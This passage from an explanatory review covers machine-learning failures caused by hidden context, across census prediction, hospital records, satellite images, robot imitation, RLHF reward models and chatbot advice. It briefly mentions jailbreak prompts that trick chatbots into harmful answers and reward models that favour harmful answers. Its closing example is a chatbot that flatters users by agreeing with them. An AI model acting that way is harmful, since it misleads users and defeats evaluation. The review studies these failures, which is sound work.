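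A unique estimate can still be wrong. If 90% of the target's graduates are engineers, the group's employment rate is 71%, but the line still gives 65%. The proof shows that every bridge function that fits the sources gives the same prediction for the target, but that prediction is right only if the average outcome within each class stays the same. Rahiminasab and colleagues impose a condition meant to exclude such hidden differences, but it constrains only the source data, and any source outcomes satisfy it when there are exactly as many sources as classes.

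Developers can check whether the sources are different enough by measuring the number of independent ways the proxy's distribution varies between them. They cannot directly check whether the proxy captures the differences that matter for the outcome. Rahiminasab and colleagues suggest an indirect sign: if better proxies or more varied sources increase this number but predictions in the target don't improve, the proxy is probably missing something. But developers need outcomes from the target to see this.

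Their own method uses a few target outcomes and chooses which cases to send to an expert for a proxy judgement, which can be expensive. They tested it on five datasets with simulated hidden variables, proxies and outcomes, although two of the datasets had real census or clinical features. After the largest shift in the census data, the method's squared error was 0.132, compared with 0.150 for Tsai and colleagues' method, 0.158 for training on a few target outcomes without a proxy, and 0.128 for a version with access to all the target data. After the smallest shift, an existing method did better in three of the five datasets.

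### A separate model for each hidden value

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2024) infers the hidden variable and trains a predictor for each of its values. First, a neural network learns to predict the proxy from the features through a narrow middle layer with one slot per hidden value, which sorts the cases into classes. A second network then learns a separate final layer for each class and averages the layers' predictions, weighting each by the probability that the case belongs to that class. The method needs no proxy in the target, where it estimates from the features how the class sizes have changed and adjusts the weights. If there is no proxy in the source either, the dataset that each case came from can replace it.

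The method assumes that the hidden variable has a limited number of values, and that each value is the most likely one for some people, given their features. Prashant and colleagues argue that this becomes more plausible with more features. The data can show how many classes the proxy distinguishes, but not whether a class corresponds to a real trait or whether its outcome rule holds in the target.

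The method was tested on census data by withholding a recorded variable. In the first three tasks below, the share of people with a particular value of that variable was 5% in the training data and 95% in the test data.

| Task | Withheld variable | Ordinary training | Best of seven other methods | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | disability | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Public health insurance | age | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
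| Long commute | state | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| Income | state | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Recent move | state | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.8% |

The separate models did best every time, although three of the other methods received the withheld variable during training. The tests favoured the separate models in other ways, because the targets contained the same hidden groups as the training data, and the proxies for the insurance and commuting tasks were synthetic. The income test set was 90% Puerto Rican, 5% Californian and 5% South Dakotan. Based on the shares of low earners that Liu and colleagues report for these places, answering "below $50,000" for everyone would be right about 87% of the time, and the method's advantage over that is about one percentage point.

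### Letting the relationship depend on the environment

Reddy and colleagues take methods like this as support for their view that a model should learn how features relate to outcomes in each environment instead of a single invariant rule. Their simulation of a reversed relationship shows how a model can do this without a proxy. In one version, with U the hidden variable, the equations are

X = 0.3U + noise  and  Y = X − 2U + noise

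The environments differ in the mean of U. Suppose the mean is −2 in one training environment and 2 in another, and that U within each environment and the noise in X both have a standard deviation of 1. In a regression on the pooled data, Y falls by about 1.07 for each unit increase in X, but within either environment it rises by about 0.45.

The mean of X in an environment is 0.3 times the mean of U, so it shows how far U has shifted. Adding this mean as an input changes the regression to 0.45 × X − 6.12 × (mean of X), which gets the direction of the relationship between X and Y right. In a new environment where U averages 4, X averages 1.2 and Y averages −6.8. The regression predicts −6.8 on average with the environment's mean and about −1.3 without it.

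Summary statistics of the features help only if the features move because of the hidden variable. Suppose X rises by 1.2 in the target for an unrelated reason while U averages zero. The features look the same as before, but Y now averages 1.2, and the model still predicts −6.8. In the example of the swapped exam results, the features have the same distribution in both places, so their summary statistics don't help.

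The model must also learn the effect of the mean from very few examples, because each environment provides only one value of the mean, however many people it covers. With two environments, a curve could fit as well as a straight line. Reddy and colleagues also tried nonlinear equations with neural networks and boosted trees. The summary statistics improved predictions even when the hidden variable's values barely overlapped between environments, but proxies for that variable helped more.

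An invariant rule can still be the better choice when developers know nothing about the target. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2026) defines a predictor with a strong form of invariance and proves that it is worst-case optimal for the shifts in the paper's model, even with hidden confounding. Reddy and colleagues' approach can outperform such a rule in a particular target if the target's features show how the hidden variable has changed.

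### Describing people and places in words

Some facts about a place are easier to describe in text than to record as a column in a table. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned each row of census data into sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]". A language model converted the text into 4,096 numbers, called an *embedding*, and a small neural network learned to predict the outcome from them. For some models, they added a second embedding of facts about the state, such as the "Economy" information from Wikipedia or background written by GPT-4.

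They trained models on one state and tested them on another, for every ordered pair among 51 states and territories and for three outcomes, giving 7,650 shifts. They scored models by macro F1, which weights both classes of an outcome equally, so a model that always predicts the more common class scores badly. The table shows how often the embedding model beat every method that used the tabular data directly, including boosted trees and DRO. It counts only shifts where the best method led the second best by more than one point.

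| Task | Embeddings alone | Embeddings, adjusted with 32 labelled target records |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Recent move | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

Even the models in the first column used 32 labelled target records to choose their settings, as did the competing methods. The models in the second column used another 32 to continue training. When Zeng and colleagues instead used all 64 records to choose settings, results were clearly worse for recent moves and insurance and slightly worse for income. Continued training helped most where the conditional shift was largest. For insurance, it added an average of 1.2 points across all 2,550 state pairs and 5.4 points across the 500 pairs with the largest conditional shift.

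Zeng and colleagues hoped that the language model's general knowledge would make up for missing variables. But its embedding of a row depends only on the row and the task description, so two people with identical records get identical embeddings. If the embedding preserves everything in the row, the conditional shift is the same as it was without embeddings. Embeddings alone would not help in the degree example. Their advantage probably comes from making the recorded features easier to learn from. The 32 target records do contain new information about outcomes. If all of them came from the degree group, there would be a more than 90% chance that most were of employed people, which is enough to correct the prediction.

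Facts about each state could supply a missing variable, but adding them had mixed results. Without continued training, the facts improved predictions of income and worsened predictions of recent moves. With continued training, the Wikipedia facts raised the insurance score by 1.4 points on average but again worsened predictions of recent moves. One likely reason is that each model trained on a single state, so it couldn't learn the effect of the state's description, just as a model trained only on Ohio's records couldn't learn the effect of the food-stamp income limit. Training on many states at once might let a model learn this effect, and developers could then test the model on states held out of training.

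### A variable that some places record more fully

The hidden variable can also be a fact about the records themselves. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, worked with a regional healthcare provider whose records listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. According to US government figures, the true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share would rise suddenly without any change in patients' health.

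Suppose 80% of patients are vaccinated, and 5% of vaccinated patients and 20% of unvaccinated patients need a hospital stay. The old form records half of the vaccinations, and the new form records all of them.

| Per 100 patients | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as vaccinated | 40 | 80 |
| Hospital stays among them | 2 (5%) | 4 (5%) |
| No vaccination recorded | 60 | 20 |
| Hospital stays among them | 6 (10%) | 4 (20%) |

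Patients with no recorded vaccination appear to have become twice as likely to need a hospital stay. This is a conditional shift, although neither the patients nor the effect of the vaccine has changed. Zhou and colleagues show that distinguishing "not vaccinated" from "unknown" in the records removes the conditional shift and leaves only covariate shift, provided that entries go missing at random or for reasons that the records fully cover. Adding an "unknown" option to the form is much cheaper than most ways of collecting a new variable.

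When the records don't distinguish a missing entry from a true "no", the share of entries that are missing generally can't be calculated. A recorded rate of 25% could mean that half of a true 50% is missing, or that nothing is. But Zhou and colleagues prove that developers need only the ratio of the recorded shares in the two places. Here the recorded share doubles from 40% to 80%. The 80 patients in every 100 with a recorded vaccination have a 5% risk, so they account for 4 of the 8 stays. The other 4 must belong to the 20 patients without a record, whose risk is therefore 20%. This calculation uses no outcomes from the new form. When the target's records are less complete than the training data, developers can instead delete entries at random from the training data until the recorded shares match, and then train any type of model.

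If vaccination itself had doubled and the old records had been complete, the recorded shares would be the same. But the correction would be wrong, because the risk for patients without a record would have stayed at 10%. Government vaccination figures could show whether vaccination had actually doubled.

The corrections worked well on artificial data that met the assumptions, but not on real records. Zhou and colleagues trained linear models in one hospital to predict deaths within 48 hours, scored them by AUROC in another, and then swapped the hospitals.

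| Model | Tested in hospital 1 | Tested in hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the other hospital, no correction | 0.593 | 0.576 |
| Corrected by formula | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| Corrected by deleting entries | 0.555 | 0.511 |
| Trained in the same hospital | 0.713 | 0.601 |

Both corrections made the predictions worse in both hospitals. Zhou and colleagues think the hospitals probably differed in more than their record-keeping. They also think entries were not missing at random, since a doctor may skip a test because of a patient's condition.

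## Learned systems whose context changes out of their sight

In the cases so far, people decided which variables a model received. A neural network that works on images builds its own features from the pixels and may discard information in the process. A system that acts over time has a further difficulty, because its past actions become part of its input.

### Features that hide the place

Cai and colleagues also applied their shift decomposition to two networks that classify land and building use from satellite images. The source images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, and the two sets also differ in their mix of world regions. One network was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which trains on labelled source images and unlabelled target images. While DANN learns to predict land use, a second classifier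 is trained to distinguish source from target images using DANN's features, and DANN's training favours features that make this classifier fail.

The researchers ran the decomposition on each network's final-layer features instead of the images. The figures are points of added error, with standard errors of at most 0.4.

| Step | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Source features to shared features | 2.82 | 0.25 |
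| Source outcomes to target outcomes | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Shared features to target features | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN did much of what its designers intended, shrinking the two covariate steps together from 7.44 points to 1.74. But conditional shift grew by almost as much, and DANN was no more accurate on the target images than ordinary training. Part of that growth is arithmetic, because if the features have the same distribution in both places, the covariate steps must be zero and any remaining loss must appear in the outcome step.

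The training itself can cause the conditional shift, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network has to distinguish schools from warehouses among buildings with similar roofs. In dry regions 80% of these buildings are schools, and in green regions 30% are. Dry regions supply 30% of the source images and 70% of the target images. The figures match the degree example, with the landscape in place of the degree, so a network that uses the landscape is right 73% of the time in the source and 77% in the target. But the landscape also helps the second classifier, which would be right 70% of the time if it guessed "target" for dry images and "source" for green ones. DANN's training therefore pushes the network to drop the landscape, which turns a variable recorded in the images into an unmeasured one. Without it, the share of schools among identical-looking buildings goes from 45% in the source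 to 65% in the target. A network that learned from the source to answer "warehouse" is then right only 35% of the time in the target.

Cai and colleagues did not examine what their network had dropped, so this account of the satellite result is an inference. The ordinary network's outcome step of −0.04 points supports it, because a step that small gives no sign that the link between that network's features and land use had changed, although gains and losses could have cancelled.

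Whatever the network drops, making the features equally distributed also provably fails when the outcome's frequency differs between places, as *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) notes. A classifier whose features have the same distribution in both places must answer "school" equally often in both. If schools make up 45% of the images in one place and 65% in the other, the classifier's error rates in the two places add up to at least 20 percentage points, however clear the images are. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) adds that suppressing the differences between places can distort useful features.

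Developers can model the environment instead of suppressing it. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) uses the example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. If hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, in general no features of the X-ray can make the hospital irrelevant. The paper's network adds a separate number for each training hospital to the patient's score, and training estimates how much these numbers vary. For a new hospital, the model averages its prediction over that variation. If the score alone implies a 73% chance of pneumonia and the hospital numbers have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, the averaged prediction is about 65%. Averaging moves the probability closer to 50% but doesn't change the yes-or-no answer. In the paper's experiments, this method beat invariant learning. It assumes that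 the hospital's effect is unrelated to the patient's features, and it can't predict in which direction a new hospital will differ.

### Copying a teacher who knows more

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert's actions, but the expert often has information that the system lacks. In robotics, for example, developers may train a teacher in simulation on the exact position of every object, then train a student to copy the teacher from camera images alone. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes the resulting problem for a robot that pulls objects out of a pile, where two situations can produce the same image for the student but require different actions.

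*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies when a learner can work out the missing information during an episode. In its simplest test, one of five buttons is correct for the whole episode, and the expert knows which. After each press, a signal reports whether the button was correct, but the signal is sometimes wrong. The learner receives the history of presses and signals but is never told the correct button.

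Swamy and colleagues compared two kinds of training. In *behavioural cloning*, the learner predicts the expert's next action from records of the expert at work. In *on-policy* imitation, the learner acts, and training accounts for the fact that the learner's own actions produced the history it sees. Over 2,000 steps and 100 trials per setting, the on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information. The cloned learner matched the expert in some settings and failed in neighbouring ones. When it failed, it showed what the researchers call *latching*, pressing a random button and then continuing to press it, which is right in one episode out of five.

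Suppose the expert presses the correct button 90% of the time, and the signal is right 80% of the time. The learner presses A at random, and the signal reports a mistake. The expert presses A with probability 0.9 if A is correct and 0.025 if B is, so a press by the expert favors A over B by 36 to 1. The signal favors B over A by only 4 to 1. The cloned learner treats its own random press as if the expert had made it, so by Bayes' rule it gives A a 69% chance of being correct. A learner that draws no conclusion from its own press gives A a 6% chance.

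The last action resembles the nurse's tick box. In the training data it is an excellent proxy for the hidden context, but in use it reflects only the learner's guess. More history can therefore make a cloned learner worse. Swamy and colleagues found this in two simulated running tasks where the expert knew the target speed. In one, the learner observed only whether it was running too fast or too slow. In the other, it learned the target speed 200 steps into the run. Behavioural cloning performed worse when it also received the last five steps as input. DAgger, an on-policy method in which the expert labels the situations the learner reaches, did not decline sharply and eventually predicted the expert's actions better. The comparison used four runs per method.

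Their theorem guarantees that on-policy learners match the expert's average performance in the long run if the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes can be repaired. It does not cover a context that changes at every step and leaves only a momentary trace. A learner also cannot infer from the expert's behaviour what the expert did not know. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes in its model between hidden variables that the expert observes and those that the expert does not.

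*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also found that online imitation, in which the student learns from its own attempts, did better than copying fixed records. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) addresses the problem that an expert who knows where something is never searches for it. The student acts, fails, and receives the expert's action as a label for each situation. Over many episodes in which button A has just failed, the labels are spread over the other four buttons, so the student learns to try those. These labels would still never include an action that only gathers information, such as reading a map, because the expert has no reason to take it.

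### When the input contains the answer

A context can be effectively hidden even when the system receives all the relevant information. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that marks the enclosure. The robot learns to read every training map perfectly, so following the map is the better strategy in the training zoos. In new zoos, looking through the windows would be better if the robot reads fewer than 95% of the maps correctly. The map still marks the enclosure, but the robot has trained in too few zoos to be certain how to read it.

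They tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, on photographs of clothing. The program loses a point for every wrong label and may guess again until it is right. After a mistake, the program from standard training repeated the same wrong label indefinitely. Two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked down its list of likely labels, matched it on the training images and did better on new ones.

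Suppose the program gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a shirt and a 10% chance of being a coat. If it always answers "shirt", it will never get the photograph right in one case out of ten. If it tries "shirt" and then "coat", it needs 1.1 guesses on average to get it right. A program that can't remember its earlier guesses does best by choosing at random each time, with a 75% chance of answering "shirt", and needs 1.6 guesses on average.

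For larger problems, Ghosh and colleagues trained four programs on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them so that any action one of them favoured remained possible. They tested this method on four video games with 200 training levels each. On new levels, it scored clearly higher than a standard method in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard method's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of an untrained program, which did not happen with the new method.

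### Inferring the context from recent history

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) showed that a system can recover a hidden context. They trained a four-legged walking robot in simulation and then ran it on real ground without further training. How the robot should move depends on friction, the weight on its back and the strength of its motors, none of which it can measure directly on real ground.

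1. In simulation, a controller learns to walk while receiving these quantities, 17 numbers in all, which a small network compresses to eight.
2. A second network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the robot's last half-second of movements and commands. This works because a leg moves differently from the command in a way that depends on friction and weight.
3. The second network trains on walks that the robot makes with its own imperfect estimates, so it encounters its own mistakes, as an on-policy learner does.
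4. On real ground, the estimates replace the missing measurements.

The simulated tests used somewhat wider ranges than training, such as loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg, and conditions changed at random during a run. Each figure is an average over 3,000 runs.

| Controller | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Estimator switched off | 52.1% |
| Estimates the physical quantities themselves | 56.5% |
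| Robust training, no information about the context | 62.4% |
| Estimates the eight numbers from recent history | 73.5% |
| Receives the true context | 76.2% |

Using recent history gave about four-fifths of the improvement over robust training that using the true context gave. Estimating only the part of the context that should change the robot's movements was enough, and it worked better than trying to recover friction and weight themselves. The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of its runs. In one plotted run, the estimates changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed after it regained its stride, since the floor was still slippery.

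In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) extended the memory to several seconds and trained one controller on thousands of randomly generated robot bodies. They tested it in simulation on ten real robot designs that it had never controlled, scoring each robot's progress towards a goal from 0 to 1. The controller averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for controllers trained on the robot being tested. A controller that received a description of the robot's body but had a short memory averaged 0.78. A controller with an older kind of memory network averaged 0.37, so having a history as input does not ensure that a system learns to use it.

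Both results depend on overlap between training and deployment. Kumar and colleagues write that the training situations should cover what the robot will meet, and both teams could easily generate such situations in a simulator. A robot can also tolerate half a second of walking badly. The approach is less suitable where the first wrong action causes harm, or where the hidden variable affects nothing the system senses until the outcome arrives.

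### Raters whose circumstances nobody records

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers ask people to choose the better of two answers to the same question. They then fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score that predicts these choices, and train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model receives the question and the answer, but usually no information about the person who made the choice.

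*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' judgements but is not an input to the reward model. In its example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of the raters come from richer families and value an answer without the grant at 1 and an answer with it at 0. The other 20% value the answer with the grant at 10 and the answer without it at 0. The average value is 2 with the grant and 0.8 without it, but the reward model scores the answer without the grant higher because 80% of comparisons favour it.

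If a school where 70% of students have low incomes adopts the chatbot, most of its users will prefer the other answer to the same question, even though no student's preferences have changed. This is a conditional shift with income as the unmeasured variable. The source data include many low-income raters, so a reward model that received income as an input could have learned both preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual training ranks answers by their average chance of being preferred to the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that the Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model. Real reward models learn from a small sample of comparisons and must generalise between questions,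 so it is less clear which rule they follow.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves account for, and attributed the rest to hidden context. They tested this method on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Pooling the two halves makes the raters' instructions the hidden context. The researchers also measured how often ordinary reward models scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

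| Training data | r² | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 0.53 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The low r² in the last row correctly indicates that something is missing. In a second version of the method, judging each answer by the bottom of its range of scores cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% and left agreement on helpfulness at 66.2%. These figures are for reward models, which the researchers did not use to train a chatbot. The researchers also knew the hidden variable in advance. Careless rating would lower r² too, and a low r² does not show which variable to collect.

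One response is to assume several hidden groups of raters and learn a reward function for each, as *MiCRo* (2025) does, with weights that depend on the question. Pairwise comparisons may provide too little information for this. According to the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all the raters tossed coins. Full rankings would show that nobody puts B first.

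Keeping several comparisons from the same person together would also reveal the difference, since everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) takes this approach and studies whether a reward model can infer a new person's preferences from a few of their earlier choices. The reward model would use those choices in the same way that the robot uses its last half-second of movement.

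### Advice for a user the model knows little about

Context can also be missing when people use a finished chatbot. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money that anybody might ask. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, covering 14 facts such as income and debt. Another language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with one of the profiles.

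The answers averaged about 5, which the scale defines as safe, when rated for a generic user. The same answers averaged about 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable users and stayed at 5 or 6 for users with low vulnerability. An evaluation that doesn't consider who the user is can therefore pass answers that would fail for some of the people who receive them.

In a second experiment, the prompts included one, three or five facts about the user. For highly vulnerable users, the rating rose from 3 to nearly 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. Ratings did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they were most likely to mention. The two lists of five shared about four facts.

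The ratings come from a language model that the researchers did not check against human experts, and each level of vulnerability had only three profiles per topic. Even the longest prompts left out nine of the 14 facts, so the remaining gap may exist because the chatbots still lacked something important. They may also have had what they needed and given poor advice anyway.

### Telling missing information from a bad rule

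The two explanations call for different remedies. A system that lacks information needs a way to ask for it, a sensor, a longer memory or more varied training contexts. A system that has learned a bad rule or goal needs different training signals, and more information could make it better at pursuing the wrong goal. Supplying the missing information and changing nothing else tests which explanation is right. None of these studies set out to test goals this way, so the idea that the method can do so is inferred from their results.

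The walking robot's controller with robust training failed in 37.6% of runs, and the one that received the true context failed in 23.8%. Missing context therefore accounts for 13.8 points, a little over a third of the first controller's failures. The rest have some other cause, such as terrain too difficult for the controller. The equivalent experiment for the chatbots would put all 14 facts in the prompt. If the gap closed, the missing facts would be the likely cause.

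If supplying the information does not help, the system may still have learned a reasonable rule but never learned to use that kind of input. In that case, developers have to retrain it with the information included and test it again. The satellite network and the zookeeper would also fail the test, because their inputs already contained the answer. The satellite network needs training that doesn't discard the landscape, and the zookeeper needs training on more maps.

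Adding a missing fact can also improve an answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a chatbot has learned to agree with its users. When someone asks whether to take out a loan and mentions being afraid of debt, it advises against the loan. The added fact seems to have fixed the problem, but the chatbot is still agreeing with the user. A better test would add a fact that counts against what the user wants to hear, such as a large existing debt when the user is eager to borrow.
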